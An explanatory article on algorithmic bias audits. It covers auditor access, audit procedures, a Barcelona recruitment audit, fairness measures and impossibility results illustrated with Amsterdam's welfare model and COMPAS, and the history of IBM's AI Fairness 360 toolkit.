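# Algorithmic audits for bias and harm, and the fairness toolkits used in them

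## What is an algorithmic audit, and how is one carried out?

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system against stated criteria, with a reported result. Most audited systems score, rank or sort people. Employers use them to draw up shortlists, welfare offices to pick out claims for investigation, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and health services to decide who gets extra care. Journalists, academics, regulators, consultancies and the companies that build the systems all carry out audits, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that the word "audit" in a law may refer to a self-assessment or to a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

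*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more strictly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, made for the sake of accountability. Independence means that the assessors did not build the system, though they may work elsewhere in the same company. The target has to be a particular product, model or dataset, ideally one in real use, so a study of a toy model that researchers trained themselves does not count. The expectations can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. The result has to inform a judgement about the system, such as whether to change or withdraw it.

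A benchmark score meets few of these conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, and its score compares models in general, not in a particular use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes one kind of audit, the functional audit, as an extension of the benchmark in which the auditor checks whether the system still performs as intended after deployment. Routine testing differs from an audit in purpose. Engineers test a product to see whether it works, and in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) compare this with a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings. Software can likewise pass every engineering test and still breach the ethical standards its maker has announced.

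An impact assessment usually forecasts a system's effects. According to *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, it is mainly done before launch by whoever creates or commissions the system, though a second type evaluates the effects on a population afterwards. The same report divides audits into bias audits, which test one hypothesis about a system, and regulatory inspections, which check the whole system against rules. Usage is still changing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for tests of the technology and prefers "assurance" for those tests combined with a review of the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

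### Bias, harm and some vocabulary

A hypothetical benefits office wants to find claims it has overpaid, so it buys software that uses a model to score every claim from 0 to 100. The target is what the office wants the model to predict, which is whether a claim contains an overpayment. A label is the recorded value of the target for one claim. Investigators had marked thousands of past claims "overpaid" or "correct", and the model learned from these labels. The labels include the investigators' mistakes, and claims that nobody checked have no label.

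The software cannot measure carelessness or dishonesty directly, so it uses proxies, measured quantities that stand in for something else, such as the number of forms a claimant sent in late. A proxy can also be unintended, as when postcode stands in for race in a segregated city. The threshold is the score at which the office acts. If it is 70, the office investigates claimants who score 70 or more. Race, sex and disability are protected attributes, characteristics on which discrimination law or ethics forbids unequal treatment.

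Bias means that the office treats groups unequally or makes more mistakes about one group than another. It might investigate disabled people twice as often as other claimants, or wrongly suspect a larger share of them. Harm is broader. If the office wrongly investigated one claimant in twenty in every group, a comparison between groups would find no difference, but those claimants would still face questioning, and some might lose their income during the investigation or have nobody to appeal to.

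In practice, bias and harm often occur together. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, lists welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages wrongly denied to people of colour, and wrongful arrests after face recognition errors. But a system can also fail for reasons unrelated to differences between groups. Galdón-Clavell (2026) notes in *Applied and Filtered* that a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. An auditor who tested SyRI only for equal error rates would have missed the privacy violation. The AI Now Institute, which criticises policies that rely on audits, argues that the field has never settled which harms count, so an auditor, or the company paying one, can choose the least threatening questions.

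### Who audits, and with what access

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines its own system. Amazon did this with a hiring tool that discriminated against women, then abandoned the tool in 2018. In a second-party audit, the organisation hires an auditor, as the candidate-screening company HireVue did with the consultancy ORCAA. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the organisation. The news outlet ProPublica carried out such an audit in 2016 when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Birhane and colleagues distinguish only by whether the auditor has a contract with the organisation, so they count hired auditors as internal.

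The tests an auditor can run depend on the auditor's access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and look at the outputs. This is enough to run a test set, submit matched cases that differ in one detail, or search by hand for inputs that produce bad answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the evidence concerns the actual system. But the auditor cannot try every input or separate the model from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can also correct the answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

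White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its internal activity. The auditor can search for failures systematically, study the mechanism behind them, and train the model a little further to bring out dormant behaviour. Grey-box access gives part of this. Casper and colleagues add what they call outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. An auditor can use these to trace a disparity to a dataset or design decision.

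Audits of public agencies often use records of past decisions, but the records available to auditors vary widely. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives real examples. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only summary tables of correct and mistaken decisions by group from the tax authority's childcare allowance fraud detection system. The comparison between groups still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. ProPublica had individual records with COMPAS scores. La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit, had neither records nor a way to query the model when it examined the family allowance fund's fraud system in 2023, so it rebuilt the model and tested it on invented typical claimants.

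Zaccour and colleagues then measured how far an auditor can trust such material. They trained models on the records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income residents of New York State, ran a full audit of each model, and repeated it with deliberately degraded data. Summary tables stayed reliable, even with random noise added to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise extreme. Individual records were less reliable. When the model disadvantaged Black parolees by 7 percentage points, over a tenth of samples of 1,000 people wrongly showed white parolees as the disadvantaged group, as did a quarter of samples of 500. If one important variable was missing when the auditor queried the model, a large disparity could appear smaller or disappear from the results.

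Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, did worst. Every generator the researchers tried understated the disparities, and one, PrivBayes, produced records that showed equality regardless of the actual disparities. An agency that hands over a small or synthetic sample may therefore look fair when it is not, even if it acts in good faith.

### From housing tests to online audits

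The bias audit comes from social science more than from accounting. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), economists in the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised the first audit studies in the 1970s to measure racial discrimination in housing. In one form of the method, researchers send trained testers to apply in person for a home, a loan or a job. But no two testers differ only in race, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it.

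The correspondence test avoids both problems by using written applications. Researchers give the applications equal qualifications, vary only a signal of a protected attribute, usually the name, and assign the versions to employers at random. If "Emily" then gets more replies than "Lakisha", the name is the only systematic difference that could explain it. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan made the design famous in 2004, when they found that CVs with white-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with Black-sounding names. Kline and colleagues later extended the design to thousands of US employers and found the same pattern.

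Sandvig and colleagues carried the idea over to internet platforms. The older studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of them important individually, whereas an online audit usually has a single company in its sights and can expect that company to resist. They set out five designs:

- Code review. The auditor obtains the algorithm and reads it. There was a precedent in SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which listed the airline's own flights first until US regulators in 1984 ordered disclosure of the ranking criteria. Companies now guard their code, publication can help spammers, and even an expert can seldom predict what a complex program will do without running it on real data.
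- User survey. The auditor asks users what they saw, or collects their search results with their consent. This leaves the platform undisturbed, but people misremember, the sample has to include enough of the right groups, and the results seldom reveal a cause.
- Scraping. A script sends repeated queries and stores the answers. It suits public information, and it may break a platform's terms of service.
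- Simulated users, or "sock puppets". The auditor creates false accounts that differ in one attribute. Control is excellent, and sensitive subjects such as HIV status come within reach. The price is deception, and enough false accounts might disturb the very system under study.
- Recruited users. Paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, largely because a real person at the keyboard was less likely to break the law than a script.

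That last judgement reflected the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which in 2014 seemed to make scraping a crime. By 2020, district courts had ruled that probing a platform for discrimination does not violate the act, even if it breaches the platform's terms of service, according to Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK. A later Ada Lovelace Institute report, written for regulators, adds a sixth design, in which the auditor queries the system through an API, the interface a platform provides for other programs.

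Auditors now use correspondence tests on software as well as on employers. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, use language models to write the CVs, which makes it practical to repeat the test whenever a company retrains its ranking model. The authors, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, illustrate the method with 100 invented candidates, each with a neutral CV and nine variants, ranked for five jobs. A language model told to change a candidate's gender may also reword the experience, which mixes the effects of the two changes. Tests written by hand largely avoided this problem. The authors therefore fix the qualifications first and then add the signal being tested. One of their measures gave a borderline warning even on the neutral CVs, which contain no such signal, so a single borderline result is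 weak evidence of bias.

### The steps of an audit

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, published one of the most detailed audit procedures. It is designed for first-party audits before launch and has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an invented tool that screens reports of child abuse and an invented photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The sequence below has slightly more steps than theirs because outside auditors have to negotiate for things that a company's own staff can request.

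The auditor first establishes which system to audit, for what purpose, and against which standard. In the Raji procedure, the product team hands over its requirements document and a statement of its principles, and the auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. The auditors then map who takes part and what could go wrong. For the latter, Raji and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis from safety engineering, in which a team lists each foreseeable failure with its consequences and ranks the failures for testing. With the abuse tool, a false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth's potential harm is less obvious, but it may fail customers who do not smile in the expected way, including some autistic people.

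Then the auditors secure access. Inside a company, this means collecting documents against a checklist. The most important are the datasheet, which describes how the data came about, and the model card, which records what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups. Often a document doesn't exist, and the auditors have to make the team write it or write it themselves.

After gathering the material, the auditor chooses which groups to compare and which measures to use. A common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Many auditors apply the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Other measures count errors, and they can give conflicting results. Raji and colleagues insist that whether false alarms matter more than missed cases is a question about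 values. The organisation has to state its answer before the results can be used to decide whether the system is acceptable.

Testing follows the ranked list of failures. The auditors run varied user profiles through the system, try inputs they expect to break it, and chart each risk by likelihood and severity. They write up the results in a summary report, supported by a design history file, a practice from medical devices that lets a later reader reconstruct every important decision. Auditors and engineers then agree on a remedy. For the photo booth, that might mean using more varied training pictures and keeping the smile trigger off until the customer opts in on screen. For the abuse tool, it might mean cancelling the project. Raji and colleagues don't settle how close to parity is close enough, but they suggest that ethics needs agreed tolerances like those safety engineers already use.

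Finally, auditors need to repeat the audit, because systems change constantly and most bias audits happen only once or twice. A repeat can also show whether the first audit had any effect. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested three commercial face-analysis services and found that they misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. Raji and Buolamwini re-ran the test a year later and found that all three companies had released new versions with smaller accuracy gaps between groups.

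### An employment agency in Barcelona

In August 2026 Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing firm Eticas, published an audit that applies these steps across an entire organisation, Barcelona city council's development agency, Barcelona Activa. To match jobseekers with employers, the agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send shortlists to the employers. Galdón-Clavell flagged privacy and governance as possible risks but did not measure them, because the EU research project that funded the audit limited it to bias and fairness.

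The map divides the process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy. The agency assigns it to one analyst, who turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst runs the search on the platform, the platform returns a set of profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and hires. Almost every stage has a gap in its records. Nobody keeps the keywords or logs when an analyst uses the platform's filters for sex and age. Nobody knows which candidates a search left out, and analysts give no reasons for passing a candidate over.

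The auditors had about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each paired a candidate with a vacancy and listed sex, age, origin, education, sector, salary band, contract type and outcome. The auditors had no data on candidates' skills or work experience, and they couldn't inspect TalentClue's matching and ranking logic, which is also closed to the agency that relies on it. The seven stages therefore map risks, while the measurements cover only the transitions between stages that were recorded.

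Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. But Galdón-Clavell found gaps in shortlisting rates when splitting them by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
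| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Two of these ratios fall below four-fifths, both in better jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the rates were 10.4% for women and 13.3% for men, a ratio again just under four-fifths. Women's profiles also went to vacancies that paid €1,147 a year less on average, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who are 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data. The agency may fail to reach them, searches may exclude them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

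Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the tool's overall output would have passed this system, which is probably right. But anyone with the outcome records could have split them by salary or contract without following the process from end to end. Other findings did require following the whole process. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. An analyst chooses whom to shortlist from the matched candidates, so testing the search software alone would not have caught the drop, although the order in which the platform lists people may influence the analyst. The software's output also would not have shown the missing older workers, the unrecorded keywords or the vendor's secrecy.

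*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits, found that most evaluations of performance test the model, even when the auditors say they are testing a system. It cites an audit of melanoma classifiers that reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases the model detects.

The Barcelona figures show gaps in outcomes, but without data on qualifications, nobody can tell how far those gaps reflect differences between candidates, the platform's ranking or the analysts' judgement. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' preferences as the cause of the full-time gap because analysts do the matching. However, a chart in the same paper groups salaries by the "role applied to", so candidates' own choices may have played a part. One person can appear in many entries, so the half a million rows provide less independent evidence than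 their number suggests.

Some of the counts also conflict. The paper reports that gender data is missing from 24% of records, but it also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together would be nearly all the records. For candidates from outside the EU, it reports a group of 242 and a forwarding rate of 0.077%, which would be less than one person. The ratio for non-binary candidates, 0.295, is based on 285 entries, and Galdón-Clavell rightly calls it indicative. The splits by salary and contract are based on far larger numbers and deserve more confidence.

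The audit recommends that analysts document their search terms, that the agency collect data on skills and experience, and that public bodies refuse to buy a system unless the vendor supplies enough documentation for an independent assessment. Its data also support repeating audits, since an audit of 2017 alone would have found a much larger gender gap than an audit of 2022 alone. Men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points above women's in 2017 and less than 1.3 points above it in 2022. The overall rate fell from roughly 18% to 9% over the same period, probably because more people were competing for each vacancy. Halving every rate would have reduced the gap only to a little over 3 points, so women's relative position did improve, for reasons that cannot be determined from the records.

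## How is bias turned into a number, and why do the numbers disagree?

The Barcelona audit compared how often analysts shortlisted women and men. It could not compare mistakes, because the records did not show which candidates suited the job. An auditor who has a label for the right answer in each case can make many more comparisons, and these can contradict each other.

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. An applicant who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank records, summon the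 applicant to a meeting or visit the home. The city shared the model and its results by group with journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how the first version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

### The confusion matrix

The model either flags an application or passes it, and each application is labeled as worth investigating or not. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the four possible outcomes. The counts below are per 1,000 applicants in each group, calculated from the rates that Lighthouse Reports gives.

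| Outcome | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP): flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| False positive (FP): flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| False negative (FN): passed, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| True negative (TN): passed, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

False positives were 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, so those not worth investigating made up 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, of the group. The remaining 59.7% is the base rate, the share of the group labelled as having the predicted property. The model flagged 53.04% of the group, 17.68% wrongly and 35.36% correctly. Its true positive rate, the share of applicants worth investigating that it flagged, was therefore 35.36 / 59.7, or 59.2%. The same steps for Dutch applicants give a base rate of 47.0% and a true positive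 rate of 44.4%.

These base rates are suspiciously high. Lighthouse Reports had results for three sets of applicants: the data for training and testing the model, a "pre-pilot" on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and a live pilot in 2023. It says the rates are for the original model but doesn't say which set they come from. The training and test data are the more likely source, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population. But the pre-pilot fits in one respect, since non-Dutch people in it were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected, and 17.68 is 1.29 times 13.70. Whichever set they describe, the figures are useful for comparing measures but are a poor basis for estimating how many people in Amsterdam file faulty applications.

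### What each measure counts

| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (here, the share flagged) | (TP + FP) / all | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | FP / all | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

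The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, but harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the selection rate, the false positive rate and the false positive share. All four figures are correct, and each measures something different that an applicant might complain about.

Comparing selection rates addresses the complaint that officials put one group under suspicion more than another, whether or not the suspicion is justified. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the statistical parity difference, here 18.5 percentage points, and dividing one rate by the other gives a ratio. An auditor can calculate both without labels, which is why the Barcelona audit could use them. Their weakness is that even a model that made no mistakes would show a gap here. If the labels were right, such a model would flag 59.7% of non-Dutch and 47.0% of Dutch applicants.

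The false positive rate is the share of people who did nothing to deserve investigation but were flagged anyway. Among applicants with sound applications, 44% of non-Dutch applicants were flagged, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants. The true positive rate is the share of people with faulty applications who were flagged. In a welfare check, a low rate for a group means that more of its faulty applications go unflagged. When the decision brings help, as when a hospital offers extra care, a low rate means that the hospital overlooks more of that group's sick patients.

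The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. About 40% of investigators' home visits to Dutch applicants were unwarranted, against 33% for non-Dutch applicants, so Dutch applicants could complain that officials suspected them on thinner evidence. Many papers instead report precision, also called positive predictive value, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate.

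The false positive share is the fraction of a whole group that is wrongly investigated, so a difference between groups means an unequal burden. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not worth investigating, so it depends on the base rate as well as the model's mistakes. A group with a higher base rate has a smaller share of innocent members who could be wrongly investigated. That is why the non-Dutch figure is only 1.29 times the Dutch one on this measure, but 1.70 times on the false positive rate. The two names are easy to confuse, and Lighthouse Reports itself mixes them up in places.

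Calibration applies to the score rather than to the flag. A score is calibrated between groups if, at every value, the same proportion of each group turns out to have the predicted property:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, group B), for every s

Here Y = 1 means that the person has the property. A stricter version also requires the score to be the true probability, so that 60% of the people who score 0.6 are worth investigating. Calibration addresses the complaint that the same score means different things depending on who receives it. It resembles an equal false discovery rate but does not guarantee one. Suppose that scores are accurate, and that most flagged people in one group score 0.6 while most in the other score 0.9. About 40% of the flags in the first group will be mistaken, compared with about 10% in the second. The Amsterdam rates don't show whether Smart Check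 was calibrated, because they are based only on whether each person scored above or below 0.56.

The page *Group Fairness Metrics* sorts group fairness metrics into three families, based on independence (such as the selection rate), misclassification rates, and calibration. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, notes that people also call equal selection rates demographic parity, independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, suspect that the number of definitions is one reason practitioners make little use of them.

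All of these measures compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar decisions, whatever their group. Mathematically, the difference in how two people are treated may not exceed the distance between them on some scale of similarity. This addresses the complaint of a person who fared worse than someone just like them, which group averages can hide. But someone has to define the scale, and the zine *Fairness in AI systems* asks who gets to decide what similarity means. Smart Check gave the same score to any two applicants who matched on its 15 characteristics. If those characteristics define similarity, it automatically met at least the requirement that identical applicants get the same score. If the number of addresses on file should not count, two applicants who differed only in that number were alike, and the model may have treated them differently.

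### The four-fifths rule

A gap needs a threshold before anyone can act on it, and the best-known one, the four-fifths rule's impact ratio of 0.8, comes from US employment practice. Small samples produce low ratios by luck, so a significance test goes with it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, and count adverse impact only when a position fails both. If s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the group in question and the most selected group, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, the test is:

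p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The pooled rate p̂ is the rate both groups would share if group made no difference. The denominator is the typical size of a chance gap, so z is how many times larger the observed gap is. When z is 1.96 or more, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

Being selected for investigation is bad, unlike being selected for a job, so the impact ratio for Amsterdam should compare the shares of applicants who were not flagged. These were 46.96% for non-Dutch and 65.42% for Dutch applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.72, below the threshold. With 1,000 people in each group, z would be 8.3, far beyond chance, but with 50 in each it would be 1.86 and the same ratio would not be statistically significant. An auditor who treated flagging as the selection would get 0.65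 and wrongly name Dutch applicants as the disadvantaged group. The rule also works poorly for rare penalties. If an office investigates 10% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of those not investigated is 90 to 95, or 0.95, so the office passes even though it investigates one group twice as often.

The ratio also depends on whether an auditor calculates it across all applications or for each position. Bommasani and colleagues studied about four million applications screened by the hiring software company pymetrics. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When they tested each position separately, as US guidelines require, about a tenth of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests.

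The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. A ratio under 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but a ratio on either side of that threshold does not prove whether an employer broke the law. European law has its own tests, and TUe's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure where the statistical measures match the legal test.

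### The COMPAS dispute

The disagreement between measures became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores people's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records and counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender. It treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies take more interest in "medium" and "high" scores than in low ones. The rates below are calculated from the published counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

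| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate: rated medium or high risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: reoffenders rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |

ProPublica based its argument on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low-risk. After adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, the reporters still found Black defendants 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

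Northpointe answered that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. It argued that a judge sees the rating and does not know the future, so a rating should mean the same for everyone. COMPAS did well by that standard. Of the defendants rated medium or high, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised the investigation, argued that calibration was the proper test and found that COMPAS passed it. Some critics added that a cut-off between 4 and 5 was too low. But when ProPublica counted only "high" scores, the disparity in false positives grew to about three to one.

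The two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers, and the investigation had published the 63% and 59% itself. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a mistake over screening dates had left too many reoffenders in the data, raising the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts precision, which Northpointe's defence relied on, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it doesn't undermine the original complaint.

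Unequal error rates matter most when a high rating brings a penalty. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a simple policy that gives a long sentence to everyone rated high risk and a short one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. With the Broward County rates and a ten-month difference between the two sentences, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support, in which case a high rating may be a benefit.

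### The identity behind the disagreement

Chouldechova also explained why both sides could be right. The proof needs only the confusion matrix. Let p be a group's base rate. Per person in the group, the true positives are p × TPR and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision, written PPV, is the share of flags that are right, so the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. The same ratio written with the rates gives:

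(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, the right-hand side is 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592, or 43.9%. For Dutch applicants, it is 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444, or 25.9%. Both results must match the published false positive rates, and do, because the base rates were calculated from those figures. As a more independent check, the selection rate times the false discovery rate equals the share of all applicants who are false positives in both groups, to within rounding.

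Now suppose the city's model had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups. Only the term p / (1 − p) could still differ, and it is 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate would therefore have to be 1.67 times as large too, however the city adjusted the model within those constraints.

The same reasoning applies to COMPAS, where base rates of 51% and 39% and roughly equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable. But it didn't have to be the imbalance that the reporters found. COMPAS could have had equal false positive rates and similar precision if it had caught a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, though that policy would arguably have been unfair too. Northpointe could fairly say that its critics were asking for an impossible combination, and the critics could reply that somebody had still chosen how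 to distribute the errors between the two groups.

### What the impossibility result rules out

For yes-or-no decisions, the identity leads to an exact statement. If two groups have different base rates, a model cannot have equal precision, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates at once unless it wrongly flags nobody in either group. (Strictly, a model whose every flag is wrong also escapes.)

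Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem about scores. It involves three conditions: scores are calibrated, in the strict sense, within each group; people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups; and so do people who lack it. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, meaning that the data are enough to tell for certain who has the property. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a caseworker estimating risks by hand.

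Both results are about fully equalizing a particular set of measures. They do not show that narrowing one gap must widen another, although popular accounts often claim this. Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole and says that when base rates differ, reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The Amsterdam figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had held a lottery among the non-Dutch applicants it flagged and let 41% of them go.

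| Measure | Non-Dutch before | Non-Dutch after lottery | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 10.4% | 13.7% |
| True positive rate | 59.2% | 34.9% | 44.4% |

The gap in false positive rates disappears. The false discovery rate doesn't change, because a lottery releases rightly and wrongly flagged people in the same proportion. The other three gaps shrink but reverse direction. Nobody should adopt this scheme, because it treats applicants differently by nationality and discards two-fifths of the correct flags, but it does improve one measure without worsening any of the others.

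Improving the model's predictions is a more attractive way to reduce the gaps. If a new model caught 80% of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flagged 15% of sound non-Dutch and 12% of sound Dutch applications, every gap in the table would shrink. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only when no such improvements are left. An organisation that cites the theorem to excuse a disparity therefore still has to show that a more accurate model, or another threshold, would not have reduced it.

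The theorems also assume the labels are correct. In Amsterdam the labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers were too quick to call non-Dutch applications faulty, some of the 354 true positives were false positives, and the true base rates were closer together than 59.7% and 47.0%. COMPAS has a similar problem because its labels record arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. None of the formulas in this section can detect biased labels, because every error rate counts a prediction as correct when it matches the label.

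Because full equality is not possible, someone has to decide which measure takes priority. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one, but they explain the problem with violating each. If scores are not calibrated, an official has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. If the average scores of innocent people differ between groups, innocent people in one group receive higher scores on average, though they have done nothing to warrant them.

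The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) tells developers to start with the harm a system could do and the groups it could hurt, then follow a decision tree to a measure. It appeared in May 2022, the same month the city's analysts ran their first bias test on Smart Check. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The choice is defensible, since the harm comes from the investigation itself. But it meant the city set out to remove the smallest of the three disparities against non-Dutch applicants. Even if the city's later correction of the model had met its target exactly, a sound application from a non-Dutch resident could still have been more likely to be flagged than one from a Dutch resident.

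## What does AI Fairness 360 measure and change?

People have to choose the measure, as Amsterdam did, but software can do the calculations. AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, is a free, open-source library for measuring and reducing differences between groups in data and in a model's predictions. IBM released it in September 2018, hoping that companies would use algorithms that until then had existed mainly in research papers. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a first version with 71 measures and nine mitigation algorithms, which change the data, the training or the decisions.

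In July 2020, IBM handed the project to the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI. LF AI (2020) announced the move that September, along with the transfer of two other IBM toolkits. Development has since slowed. The latest version, 0.6.1, dates from 8 April 2024 according to piwheels' *aif360*, and PyPI, the main index of Python packages, listed nothing newer in October 2026. The code itself was last changed on 13 November 2025, according to Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360*. In early 2025, RepositoryStats counted 149 open issues and 56 proposed code changes awaiting a decision. Good First Issue listed 210 open issues that December, probably counting both, which would mean the backlog had barely changed.

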